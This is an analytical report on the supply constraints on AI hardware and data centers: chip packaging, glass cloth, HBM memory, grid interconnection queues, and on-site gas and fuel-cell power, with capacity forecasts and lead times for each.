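The two forecasts give a rough measure of how far packaging capacity can respond to a surprise. TSMC will have about 18% more capacity than originally expected in the October 2024 report, just over two years after that report, and 48% more than DIGITIMES forecast, a year and a half after that forecast. The lower figure is probably closer to the true response, because TSMC had already ordered tools for 2026 by October 2024, and DIGITIMES may have misjudged TSMC's plans. But even 18% means that TSMC could add substantial capacity after its first round of orders.

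TSMC also has trouble forecasting its own needs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that by July 2026 the company needed 1.9 times as many tools as it had estimated in late 2025. That figure covers both fabs and packaging.

Doubling wafer capacity also doesn't double the number of accelerators, because the packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure them in reticles, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC's first CoWoS-L packages, which entered volume production in 2024, covered 3.5 reticles, and by August 2026 it was mass-producing packages of 5.5. By area, a wafer holds about 36% fewer of the larger packages, so if every customer switched to them while wafer capacity doubled, the number of packages would rise by only 27% (2 × 3.5 ÷ 5.5). Computing power would grow faster than the number of packages, because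 each one would hold more silicon.

If supply covers 80% of demand, it has to grow by a quarter to close the 20% gap, which takes about five months at a growth rate of 68% a year. Demand keeps growing in the meantime, so capacity can expand at this pace every year and still be five months behind. If an unexpected technique raised demand further, packaging alone would probably add months rather than years to the wait for hardware.

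People close to TSMC disagree about how tight CoWoS supply still is. Chiam and colleagues thought in March 2026 that it was easing. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). But in August, He Jun, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said supply was "very close" to demand (Wallstreetcn, 2026, *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory*). Reports in October that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10% to 20% suggested that customers were still competing for capacity.

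Testing may also be limiting output. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long as Hopper. Testing as many Rubins as Hoppers would then require up to seven times the testing capacity.

### Substrates and glass cloth

He Jun expects the next shortage to be in substrates, the small boards at the bottom of the package, and thinks it will be second only to the memory shortage in the coming years. An accelerator's substrate has layers of an insulating film called ABF around a core that contains glass cloth. Large, hot packages warp easily, so the core needs T-glass, a cloth that barely expands when heated.

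One Japanese company, Nittobo, supplies roughly 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Nittobo melts the raw material in electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spins the glass into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. Other companies then press the cloth with resin and copper into laminates, which substrate makers use to build the cores.

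The shortage has lengthened lead times at each of these stages. Laminates for these uses normally took 8 to 10 weeks, but by March 2026 buyers were waiting more than 20. Goh (2026), in *Global shortage of glass fiber cloth continues*, reports a lead time of 140 days (20 weeks) for advanced circuit-board laminates and says that even the standard grade had gone from 3 days to about 4 weeks. An analyst at the brokerage Yuanta said that T-glass suppliers had stopped quoting lead times.

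New T-glass capacity takes much longer to build than a packaging line. According to the market research firm Prismark, cited in ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*, demand passed Nittobo's capacity in the second half of 2024, when several large technology companies visited Nittobo to ask it to invest. The first output from its big expansion in Fukushima is due in mid-2027, two and a half to three years later.

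Nittobo has since expanded its plans. In August 2026 it planned to triple capacity by the fiscal year ending in March 2029, and its president said that even this "will not be enough", according to TrendForce. In November it added another ¥20 billion (about $127 million) of investment and raised the target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). The larger plan implies growth of at most a little over 50% a year, while TSMC plans to expand CoWoS by more than 60% in 2027. Larger packages also need more glass, so glass cloth could limit output just as the packaging lines catch up.

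Other suppliers could prevent that. By Prismark's count, four competitors together already have 300,000 to 350,000 square metres of capacity, against Nittobo's 500,000, which is about 60% of the world's total. Nittobo still has a 90% share of supply, probably because its competitors' yields are low and the biggest chip buyers have insisted on its cloth. The Austrian substrate maker AT&S told Industriemagazin's *Tempo hat den Markt überrascht* that it was working on five alternative suppliers and that their yields were improving. If Nvidia and Google approved these other cloths, supply could rise faster than Nittobo can build furnaces. The Taiwanese company Nan Ya Plastics will also weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027.

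Shortages affect some companies much more than others. Nvidia noticed the shortage early and booked large quantities of wafers, CoWoS capacity, T-glass, substrates and memory, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*. Google and others didn't reserve every part in time and ended up with plenty of some components and too few of others. If one of those companies discovered a valuable technique, it could be short of hardware even while total supply was growing fast.

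### How HBM is made, and what it displaces

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The manufacturer produces DRAM dies with vertical copper connections through them, thins the wafers and stacks 8 or 12 dies on a base die. The base die handles communication with the processor. The manufacturer then tests the finished stack and ships it to the packager.

Stacking memory dies uses a lot of silicon. The vertical connections take up space on every die, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of being added correctly, about 92% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 89% of 12-layer ones. Customers also want speeds that memory makers find hard to reach at acceptable yields.

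Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is heading towards four with the new generation, HBM4. While the number of wafers is fixed, the trade-off follows directly:

ordinary memory lost = extra HBM × wafer capacity per bit of HBM ÷ wafer capacity per bit of ordinary DRAM

One extra unit of HBM therefore costs three units of ordinary memory, or nearly four with HBM4.

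Their figures imply industry-wide demand of about 396 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, of which about 35 billion, or 9%, is HBM. At three times the wafers per bit, HBM takes up about 22% of DRAM wafers. Raising HBM output by a fifth would then mean making almost 6% less of other DRAM.

Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some of those wafers. If shipments of consumer devices fell by a quarter, Chiam and colleagues calculate, the freed wafers could hold about 28 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. Used for HBM, the same wafers would yield a third as many bits, enough for about 27% of the year's HBM demand. A 10% fall in shipments would free enough for about 11%. Chiam and colleagues think memory makers have already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%, so little of that gain would be new.

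### High prices for ordinary memory work against HBM

In February 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. SK Hynix had already sold its entire 2026 output, and by October 2026 it had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

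Such a price rise will increase supply over several years, but within a year it mainly makes the existing supply more profitable. Even if memory makers had responded to a 130% price rise by producing 10% more than they had planned, the elasticity of supply would be only 0.08.

The rise in ordinary memory prices weakens manufacturers' incentive to make the HBM that AI companies need. Suppose a wafer yields either 300 units of ordinary memory at $1 each or 100 units of HBM at $5 each. The wafer earns $300 as ordinary memory and $500 as HBM, so the manufacturer has good reason to switch to HBM. If ordinary memory then rises by 130% to $2.30 while a contract holds HBM at $5, the ordinary wafer earns $690. HBM would have to rise by 38%, to $6.90, to match that revenue, and by more to cover the extra cost of stacking.

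Something close to this happened in 2026. Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or exceeded those on contracted HBM, which removed the usual reason to convert more wafers to HBM. They expect that customers who want more HBM will have to offer higher prices in the negotiations for 2027. AI companies can probably afford that. But buyers and suppliers set HBM prices in periodic negotiations, so a breakthrough just after one round might not affect allocation much until the next.

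AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM. Nvidia's Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin GPUs, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor. If memory makers switched too many wafers to HBM, servers might run short of ordinary memory even if there was enough HBM for their GPUs.

### New memory plants

The three large manufacturers are all building, and the first of these projects is due at the end of 2027.

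| Plant | Work planned there | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Cheongju | packaging and testing of HBM | complete at the end of 2027 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek P5 | DRAM | online by 2028 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | HBM | first output in 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | advanced packaging for HBM | US production base for HBM by 2030 |

SK Hynix's two plants in the table will let the company turn more of its DRAM wafers into HBM, leaving fewer for ordinary memory as described above, but they won't make any more wafers. They also take less time to build than wafer capacity. Construction at Cheongju was due to start in April 2026 and finish about 20 months later, compared with Chey's figure of four to five years for extra wafers.

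SK Hynix could afford to spend more on capacity. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company made an operating profit of ₩83.3 trillion (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about twice the ₩40 trillion minimum it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. In October it also announced plans to return a total of ₩100 trillion to shareholders, though much of that cash comes from one-off gains on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker.

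One plausible reason memory makers are holding back is that they fear another glut. They have built too much in past booms, and SK Hynix's shares have lost about half their value since their mid-2026 peak because investors worry that AI spending will slow. Long-term agreements make expansion less risky by committing customers in advance, but they also leave less memory for unexpected demand. SK Hynix has already promised more than half of its output for the next two years.

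SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said at the groundbreaking in Indiana in August 2026 that he expected the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). He saw no sign of oversupply and thought that even in a downturn, demand would fall slowly or level off. A month earlier, he had said 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices*.

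Kwak has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one sign long contracts at high prices. The investment bank UBS gave a much earlier date, expecting DRAM to be short until at least the second quarter of 2028. Both forecasts also depend on AI demand, which packaging forecasters misjudged even a year ahead. Kwak's claims about capacity deserve more weight than his date for the end of the shortage, because the dates of the new plants support them.

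### One year and three years ahead

If a new technique unexpectedly raised demand for accelerators in January, TSMC could order packaging tools that month, receive them around September and have some running in an existing building by the end of the year. The two CoWoS forecasts imply an unplanned increase between 8% and 30% a year, and the first year's increase would probably be near the bottom of that range because of the wait for tools. Outside packagers with spare lines could add some capacity sooner.

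Memory makers couldn't add any wafers in that year beyond those already planned. They could make perhaps 10% more HBM by taking wafers from ordinary memory, and more if phone and PC sales collapsed. But they would need enough equipment to stack and test it, and HBM buyers would have to outbid buyers of ordinary DRAM, which is very profitable to make. So the possible one-year gains for AI companies are similar in size, but in memory almost all the gain comes at the expense of other buyers.

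Packaging supply can respond far more over three years. TSMC could order several more rounds of tools and fill new buildings, and Intel and the outside packagers could take on chips whose designers had planned to use them from the start. Existing plans already call for CoWoS capacity of about 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, double the 2026 figure. Substrates and glass cloth are more likely to limit output than the packaging lines, but Nittobo has needed about three years to turn requests for more cloth into new output.

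If Chey's estimate is right, three years is still too short to add memory wafers by building a new plant, since a plant decided on in late 2026 would deliver its first wafers in late 2030 at the earliest. Most of the capacity that will arrive by 2029 is already planned. South Korea aims to double its memory capacity within five years, which is about 15% a year, or 50% over three years if the growth is even. If memory makers everywhere kept that pace and put all of the increase into HBM, the wafers for HBM would more than triple, while phone, PC and server makers would have roughly the number of wafers they have now. HBM output in bits would grow only about 2.5-fold, because HBM4 needs more wafer capacity for each bit. A breakthrough in late 2026 could still influence how much of the increase in wafers goes to HBM.

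## Connecting a data center to the grid

Most data centers get their electricity from the public grid, and connecting a large new one can take longer than building a chip fab. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of Northern Virginia, said in 2024 that data centers needing more than 100 megawatts (MW) could wait up to seven years for a connection.

The wait of about five years often quoted in discussions of grid delays is typical for new power plants in the United States, not data centers. Utilities and grid operators have mostly handled requests to supply electricity to the grid separately from requests to draw it, and there is no comparable national figure for data centers.

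### From request to energization

A power plant developer sends a request to the regional grid operator or utility and joins the interconnection queue. Engineers study how the plant would affect nearby lines and substations, which upgrades it would need and how much of their cost the developer should pay. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement. They then build the upgrades and the plant, which starts to deliver power.

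A data center's developer usually goes first to the local utility, which studies whether its lines can carry the extra load. For a large project, the regional grid operator also checks the effect on the wider network. The developer then signs an agreement that settles who pays for the upgrades, and the utility builds them. The last step is energization, when current first flows to the site. PJM (2025), the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, told federal regulators that utilities have to stay involved in these studies because they own the equipment and know it best.

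A shortage of power plants can also hold up data centers. PJM runs auctions in which it pays plants to be available in a future year, and the last two didn't attract enough plants. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. A data center in PJM's region could have a finished connection and still face power cuts when demand is highest.

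### Why one withdrawal affects other projects

Suppose three developers each want to connect 200 MW to a line that has room for 300 MW. Together they need an upgrade that costs $60 million, so each pays $20 million. If one of them withdraws, the remaining 400 MW still exceeds the limit, and the other two owe $30 million each. If the higher bill leads a second developer to withdraw, the last project fits on the existing line without an upgrade. Engineers have to redo the study after each withdrawal.

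Late withdrawals cause the most trouble because other developers have already planned around the study results. In *Queued Up*, the annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) of requests to connect power plants to the grid, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found that more than a third of 2024 withdrawals came during or after the last detailed study. They knew the stage for only a third of withdrawn projects, so the true share could be quite different.

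Grid operators now try to get weak projects to leave the queue early. They study requests in groups, ask for larger deposits and require developers to show that they control the land. This seems to be working. Power projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In one group in the central United States, developers withdrew 126 projects after seeing their first study results.

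### How long power plants wait

LBNL collects queue records from the seven US regional grid operators and 50 other areas, which together have about 98% of the country's generating capacity. The latest edition came out in July 2026 and covers requests up to the end of 2025. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the median time from request to operation is now more than five years for completed projects, and the median time from request to agreement is well over three years.

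By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers had requested between 2000 and 2020 was operating, and developers had withdrawn 75% of it. Even after signing an agreement, developers withdraw more than 40% of the time.

Rand and colleagues found that the median time between agreement and operation also rose, from 11 months for plants completed in 2007 to 35 months for those completed in 2024. They attribute California's especially long delays mainly to causes outside the queue, such as permits, unfinished transmission lines and the search for buyers. Faster studies would therefore remove only part of the wait.

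### Why the median is a poor forecast

The five-year median covers only plants that have just opened, not projects that withdrew or are still waiting. These plants typically applied around 2020, and the rules have since changed, so a new applicant could face a shorter wait. Interconnection.fyi, which compiles the data for LBNL, reports that the median fell from 5.5 years for plants completed in 2025 to 4.8 years for those completed in the first half of 2026.

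The median also depends on which regions supply data. In the previous edition, 144 of the 264 projects behind the 2024 median were in Texas, and four of the seven regional grid operators contributed none. Texas signs agreements faster than most regions because it lets plants connect without first upgrading the wider network. When lines are full, the Texas grid operator orders some plants to produce less.

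Growth in applications also distorts the median wait. Suppose 40% of projects take three years and 60% take seven. If 100 developers applied seven years ago and 200 applied three years ago, 60 slow projects and 80 fast ones will open this year. Their median wait is three years, even though most new applicants will wait seven. US applications surged between 2013 and 2023, so past medians may have been too low. Applications have since fallen, which will eventually push the median up.

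Data center planners would find it more useful to know the chance that a power plant requested today will be running in, say, four years. Estimating that chance would require counting the projects that withdrew and those still waiting.

### How long data centers wait

Dominion, the utility, estimates that connecting a data center to the grid in Northern Virginia can take up to seven years. It had previously quoted three to four years. Developers there also need permission from local government. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

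The best evidence on waits across the whole PJM region is indirect. In November 2026 PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single 12-month process. According to PJM's filing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, this "should be twice as fast as the current process". If so, studies now take around two years, and developers still have to wait for the upgrades after that.

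A new data center in Texas currently faces an open-ended wait for a grid connection, because the governor paused approvals in August 2026. The *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, defines stages for large loads, from projects without any studies to those already drawing power. The megawatts at each stage don't show how long a project has waited.

Ireland restricted connections much earlier. Data centers used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023, and by 2022 the grid operator, EirGrid, had in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator decided that new data centers could connect again if they provided enough generation or storage to match their demand.

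### Why the Texas queue is so large

Clean Power Press (2026) reports that large loads seeking connection in Texas totaled 226 gigawatts (GW) in late 2025. By June 2026, the total was about 474 GW, and data centers made up around 90% of it, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT's record peak demand is only a little over 90 GW.

| Large loads in Texas | GW | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 226 | November 2025 |
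| Requests in the queue | 474 | June 2026 |
| Expected to qualify for the first group study | 21.7 | mid-2026 |
| Approved to energize | 9.0 | March 2026 |
| Observed operating | 3.9 | March 2026 |

The queue more than doubled in about seven months. The need for computing in Texas can't have grown by 248 GW in that time, since that is well over twice the record demand of the whole grid.

Much of the growth comes from duplicate requests. A company that wants one campus can request power at several sites and build at whichever is approved first. Several developers competing for the same tenant may also each file a request. If every real project appeared four times, the 474 GW would represent about 119 GW of projects, and some of those would still fail to find customers or funding.

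Requesting a connection also costs little compared with building a data center. Texas asks for financial security of $50,000 per MW, according to Enverus, an energy data company. That is $50 million for a 1 GW campus, which would cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdrew would get back only 20% of what remained after paying the utility's costs. Losing at least $40 million would hurt a speculator with no tenant, but a large AI company might accept the loss to keep a second site available.

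A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires developers to disclose duplicate requests within the state and prove that they control a site. Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the state's utility commission, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Disclosure within Texas doesn't show whether a developer has also applied in Ohio or Virginia.

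The 21.7 GW estimate also comes from Enverus and covers 55 projects that it expected to qualify for ERCOT's first group study. It's a better guide to near-term demand than the whole queue, though Enverus chose the screening criteria itself. Even this smaller amount equals almost a quarter of the Texas grid's record peak demand.

The two lowest figures in the table come from ERCOT updates compiled by lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. Operating load was less than 1% of the queue, but that isn't a success rate, because over half of the queue by capacity was added after November 2025, too recently for any large data center to have gone from request to operation.

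### Transformers and switchgear

A large data center takes high-voltage power through its own substation. Transformers there lower the voltage, and switchgear, which includes circuit breakers, lets operators disconnect equipment and isolate faults. The utility may also need more transformers and switchgear on its side of the connection.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported in June 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years) to arrive. The average lead time for transformers had risen from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks. The problem wasn't limited to the United States, as the International Energy Agency also found waits of up to four years for large transformers in early 2025. High-voltage circuit breakers can also take years to arrive.

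A developer can order equipment for its own substation before it has approval for the connection, because it knows roughly how much power it wants. If one site falls through, it may be able to use a transformer of a common size at another. The risk is that the utility later specifies a different voltage or layout.

Equipment for the public network is harder to order early, because the study determines what the network needs. Federal rules for power plants partly solve this with an engineering and procurement agreement, under which the developer pays the utility to order equipment that takes a long time to deliver before the final interconnection agreement is signed. The developer bears the cost if the project fails. Dominion similarly lets data-center developers authorise engineering and construction by letter before they sign a contract for service.

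Ordering transformers early helps companies that have planned a site for years. A developer reacting to an unexpected breakthrough would start at the back of the manufacturers' queue unless it could buy a transformer that someone else had ordered.

### The federal rules

The rules for connecting data centers are changing, but few of the changes were in force by early December 2026.

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for loads above 20 MW. He asked it to act by the end of April 2026. His proposal included standard deposits, penalties for withdrawing, and faster connections for data centers that can reduce their power use. It would also have made each large load pay the full cost of its network upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored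 "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

FERC had traditionally left the connection of large loads to others, and its authority to take over was uncertain. On June 18, 2026, it took the narrower step of ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to either justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. The Texas grid operator wasn't among them because most of the state's grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction.

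The orders didn't change any rules by themselves. By December 1 all six operators had filed proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares. Most would require more money from developers early on, which should discourage duplicate requests. But they differ a good deal. For example, New England's operator would require data centers that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply, while the operator in the central states would cap how much of a data center's upgrade costs other customers pay. FERC hasn't yet decided on the proposals. McGuireWoods reported that FERC also left Wright's original rulemaking open, so it could still issue a national rule.

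### PJM reopens its queue

PJM stopped reviewing new power-plant requests in 2022 to work through its backlog. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. A developer that then asked to connect a new gas plant because it expected AI to need more electricity had to wait until 2026 for PJM to begin the regular review.

The application window for the first group under the new process closed on April 27, 2026. PJM then removed 353 older projects, totaling 43.1 GW, that hadn't reapplied. In July it opened a temporary fast track for large power plants. Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks* reports that PJM accepts up to 10 fast-track requests a year and aims to reach an agreement on each within 10 months.

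PJM's proposed joint process for plants and data centers will take longer to start. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days of its November filing, but it expects the first application window to open only in late November 2027. The study would take 12 months, so the first results would come in late 2028.

Reforms at grid operators other than PJM have also kept new applicants waiting. California's operator accepted no new power-plant requests in 2024, and the operator in the central states delayed one of its application windows. These reforms may well shorten waits later in the decade, but in the short run they have sometimes stopped new projects from joining the queue.

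### The Texas pause

ERCOT used to study large loads one at a time. In June 2026 Texas regulators approved a new process in which ERCOT studies loads of 75 MW or more in groups, starting with Batch Zero. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that projects with completed earlier studies could qualify for Batch Zero, and that many would keep the capacity those studies had allocated.

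On August 3, soon after the process began, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect. ERCOT had been due to tell utilities four days later how it had classified each project, but it had to hold back Batch Zero until the audit was finished. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects.

The agency resumed reviewing permits on November 16, but that didn't lift the pause on grid connections. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and discuss it with the state's utility commission on December 17, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six had indicated they would let it publish their individual answers, so outsiders may learn little about which requests are real.

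The pause may continue after the audit ends. Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in the November election and takes office on January 19, 2027. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she promised during the campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

The pause doesn't apply to data centers already under construction with an approved connection, as Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) explains. It also doesn't apply to those that generate their own power and don't need the grid. Sites due to open in the next year or so can mostly go ahead, while newer projects have to wait.

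### Does the grid set the pace?

Waits for a grid connection limit how many data centers open in a given year less than their length suggests, because developers start so far ahead. For example, Lancium, the developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, announced a campus there in 2021, mainly for bitcoin mining. Oracle had received six of the campus's eight buildings by September 2026. Epoch AI estimates their capacity at 618 MW and thinks the last two buildings came online around November 1. Lancium's early start let OpenAI move faster than a new applicant could.

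In March 2026, data centers and other large users in Texas were also drawing less power than they had approval for. ERCOT had cleared 9.0 GW to energize but had observed only 3.9 GW in use. A lack of finished buildings, chips or customers must have been holding back at least some of the remaining 5.1 GW or so. The spare capacity is smaller than that, though, because a new campus fills up in stages and its owner has usually promised the unused power to someone.

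Still, the grid influences even planned projects. Developers choose sites where they expect to get power, and they apply in several places because they expect some applications to fail. A company might have built a larger campus, or one closer to its customers, if connections had been easier to get.

The queue matters much more for unplanned additions. Suppose a breakthrough in December 2026 makes an AI company want another gigawatt of data centers. In the first three months, the company could perhaps speed up work on a site that already has an approved connection. Over a year, it could buy such a site or take one over from another tenant, but it would mostly be taking power that someone else had planned to use.

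Even three years might not be enough to fulfill a new connection request in PJM. If a company waited for the proposed joint process, its study would end in late 2028, leaving about one of the three years to build the upgrades. A large transformer ordered after the study could take longer than that to arrive. In Northern Virginia, the longest wait for a Dominion connection would run to late 2033. Companies with urgent needs therefore have a strong reason to generate their own power or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt.

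## Powering a data center without waiting for the grid

In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX) took over a former factory in Memphis, brought in its own generators and had a large cluster running in about four months. If other companies can do the same, grid delays limit AI hardware much less than they seem to.

### How long the building takes

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company disclosures to date the construction of large AI data centers. It measures from the first visible land clearing or construction, and counts a site as having reached one gigawatt when the whole facility, including its cooling, can draw that much power.

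The first powered hall usually takes a little over a year. SemiAnalysis put the time at around 15 months for large clusters built by companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Reaching one gigawatt takes longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that it would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, depending on the site.

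These dates and sizes are approximate. Images and permits appear at irregular intervals, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its estimates of power for computing hardware are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In that ranking, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus came first in November 2026 with 1,037 MW, and xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had 946 MW. Elsewhere, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would put it first.

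Companies' announcements are much less reliable than construction records. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, counted nearly 600 data centers, with over 30 GW of capacity, that companies once said would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 to open, with around 10 GW. SemiAnalysis, which sells similar data, rejects the claim that half of the US data centers due that year are late. Its forecast for the sites that the largest cloud companies are building themselves changed by only about 1% in six months. SynMax and SemiAnalysis can both be right if most of the missing projects never got past an announcement.

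A company that applies for grid power the day it starts construction may therefore finish its first data hall years before a slow grid connection is ready.

### Large gas turbines

A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. The largest models produce several hundred megawatts each. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them, and all three have long backlogs.

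The table draws on Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026). The total for GE Vernova is newer and comes from Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). That total includes reservations from customers who have booked a place in line but haven't made a firm order.

| Maker | Under contract in 2026 | Delivery of new orders | Factory expansion |
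|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW | 2031 | from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | after about three years | about 30 more medium-sized turbines since 2025, another 15 planned |
| Mitsubishi Heavy | 32–35 GW | – | to double the 2024 level |

Delivery dates for new GE Vernova turbines moved back three years in 15 months. In April 2025, new orders were due for delivery in 2028, according to Energy Connects' *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025). By July 2026, the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The company had 62 GW under contract in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), about half of what it has now.

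GE Vernova had raised production several times by January 2026 but was still sold out through 2028. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 3 GW and signed contracts for 20 GW. BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton thinks the expansion to 30 GW will depend on future orders.

GE Vernova has the money to expand turbine production faster, but like TSMC and the memory makers, it probably worries more about building factories that stand idle after the boom. Its earlier plan to make up to 80 large turbines a year, or about 20 GW, came with an investment of only $300 million, according to Power Technology. In the first nine months of 2026, the company returned $5.7 billion to shareholders. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was too early to say when customers would sign for 2032.

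Only some of these turbines are for data centers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers. This already seems to be happening. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said that the rush from data centers and the United States had led buyers with other uses for turbines to postpone their decisions. AI companies could also try to buy someone else's place in line or order from a smaller manufacturer. xAI, for example, has ordered five large turbines, totaling 1.9 GW, from Doosan Enerbility of South Korea.

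If a company decides in December 2026 that it needs more power, a new large turbine would arrive in late 2029 from Siemens Energy or in 2031 from GE Vernova. Large turbines therefore can't add much power to an unplanned data center within three years.

### Smaller equipment

Smaller gas turbines produce roughly 15 to 50 MW each, and some come on trailers. If a rental company has a turbine available, it can be running within weeks or months of the decision to use it. These turbines burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large modern plant, which also uses the heat in its exhaust. A gigawatt campus needs dozens of them.

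Reciprocating engines use pistons, as truck and ship engines do. They range from about 2 to 20 MW, so an operator can add them in small steps and shut some down for repairs without losing much power. New ones typically take one to two years to arrive.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cost more per kilowatt than turbines, but they emit little smog-forming pollution, which makes permits easier to get. In July 2025 Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, promised to power an Oracle data center within 90 days. It also planned to double its factory's capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a year's output could fully power only one or two of the largest AI campuses.

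Batteries make the other power sources more useful, though they produce no energy themselves. They absorb the sudden swings in demand when thousands of accelerators start or stop together, and they can carry a data center through a few hours of peak demand on the grid.

Turbines, engines and most fuel cells also need a large gas pipeline nearby. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the Colossus 2 building has only a small domestic gas line. xAI generates power at another site across the state border and sends it to the data center over its own power lines.

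### Sites that already have power

The fastest option may be to reuse a factory, bitcoin mine or old power station that already has a grid connection. OpenAI's planned site in Lordstown, Ohio, reuses a Foxconn plant, and Epoch AI expects it to draw power from the grid because the plant already has a substation. But a factory's connection is usually much too small for a gigawatt campus, and local politics can stop expansion. Lordstown, for example, has since banned future data centers.

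Former bitcoin mines often have more power, but they need better cooling and more backup equipment before they can run AI accelerators. In 2025, the mining company Core Scientific fell behind schedule converting its sites for the cloud company CoreWeave. The number of good sites is also limited, and fewer remain as AI companies take them.

### Colossus

xAI put its first Memphis cluster in a former Electrolux factory, so it didn't have to build the shell. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first work on the site to April 24, 2024. By September 2, 131 days later, the site had 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and 139 MW of power for computing. That is close to the 122 days SemiAnalysis gave in a passage that OODA Loop quotes, though SemiAnalysis was wrong to say that xAI built the cluster "from scratch".

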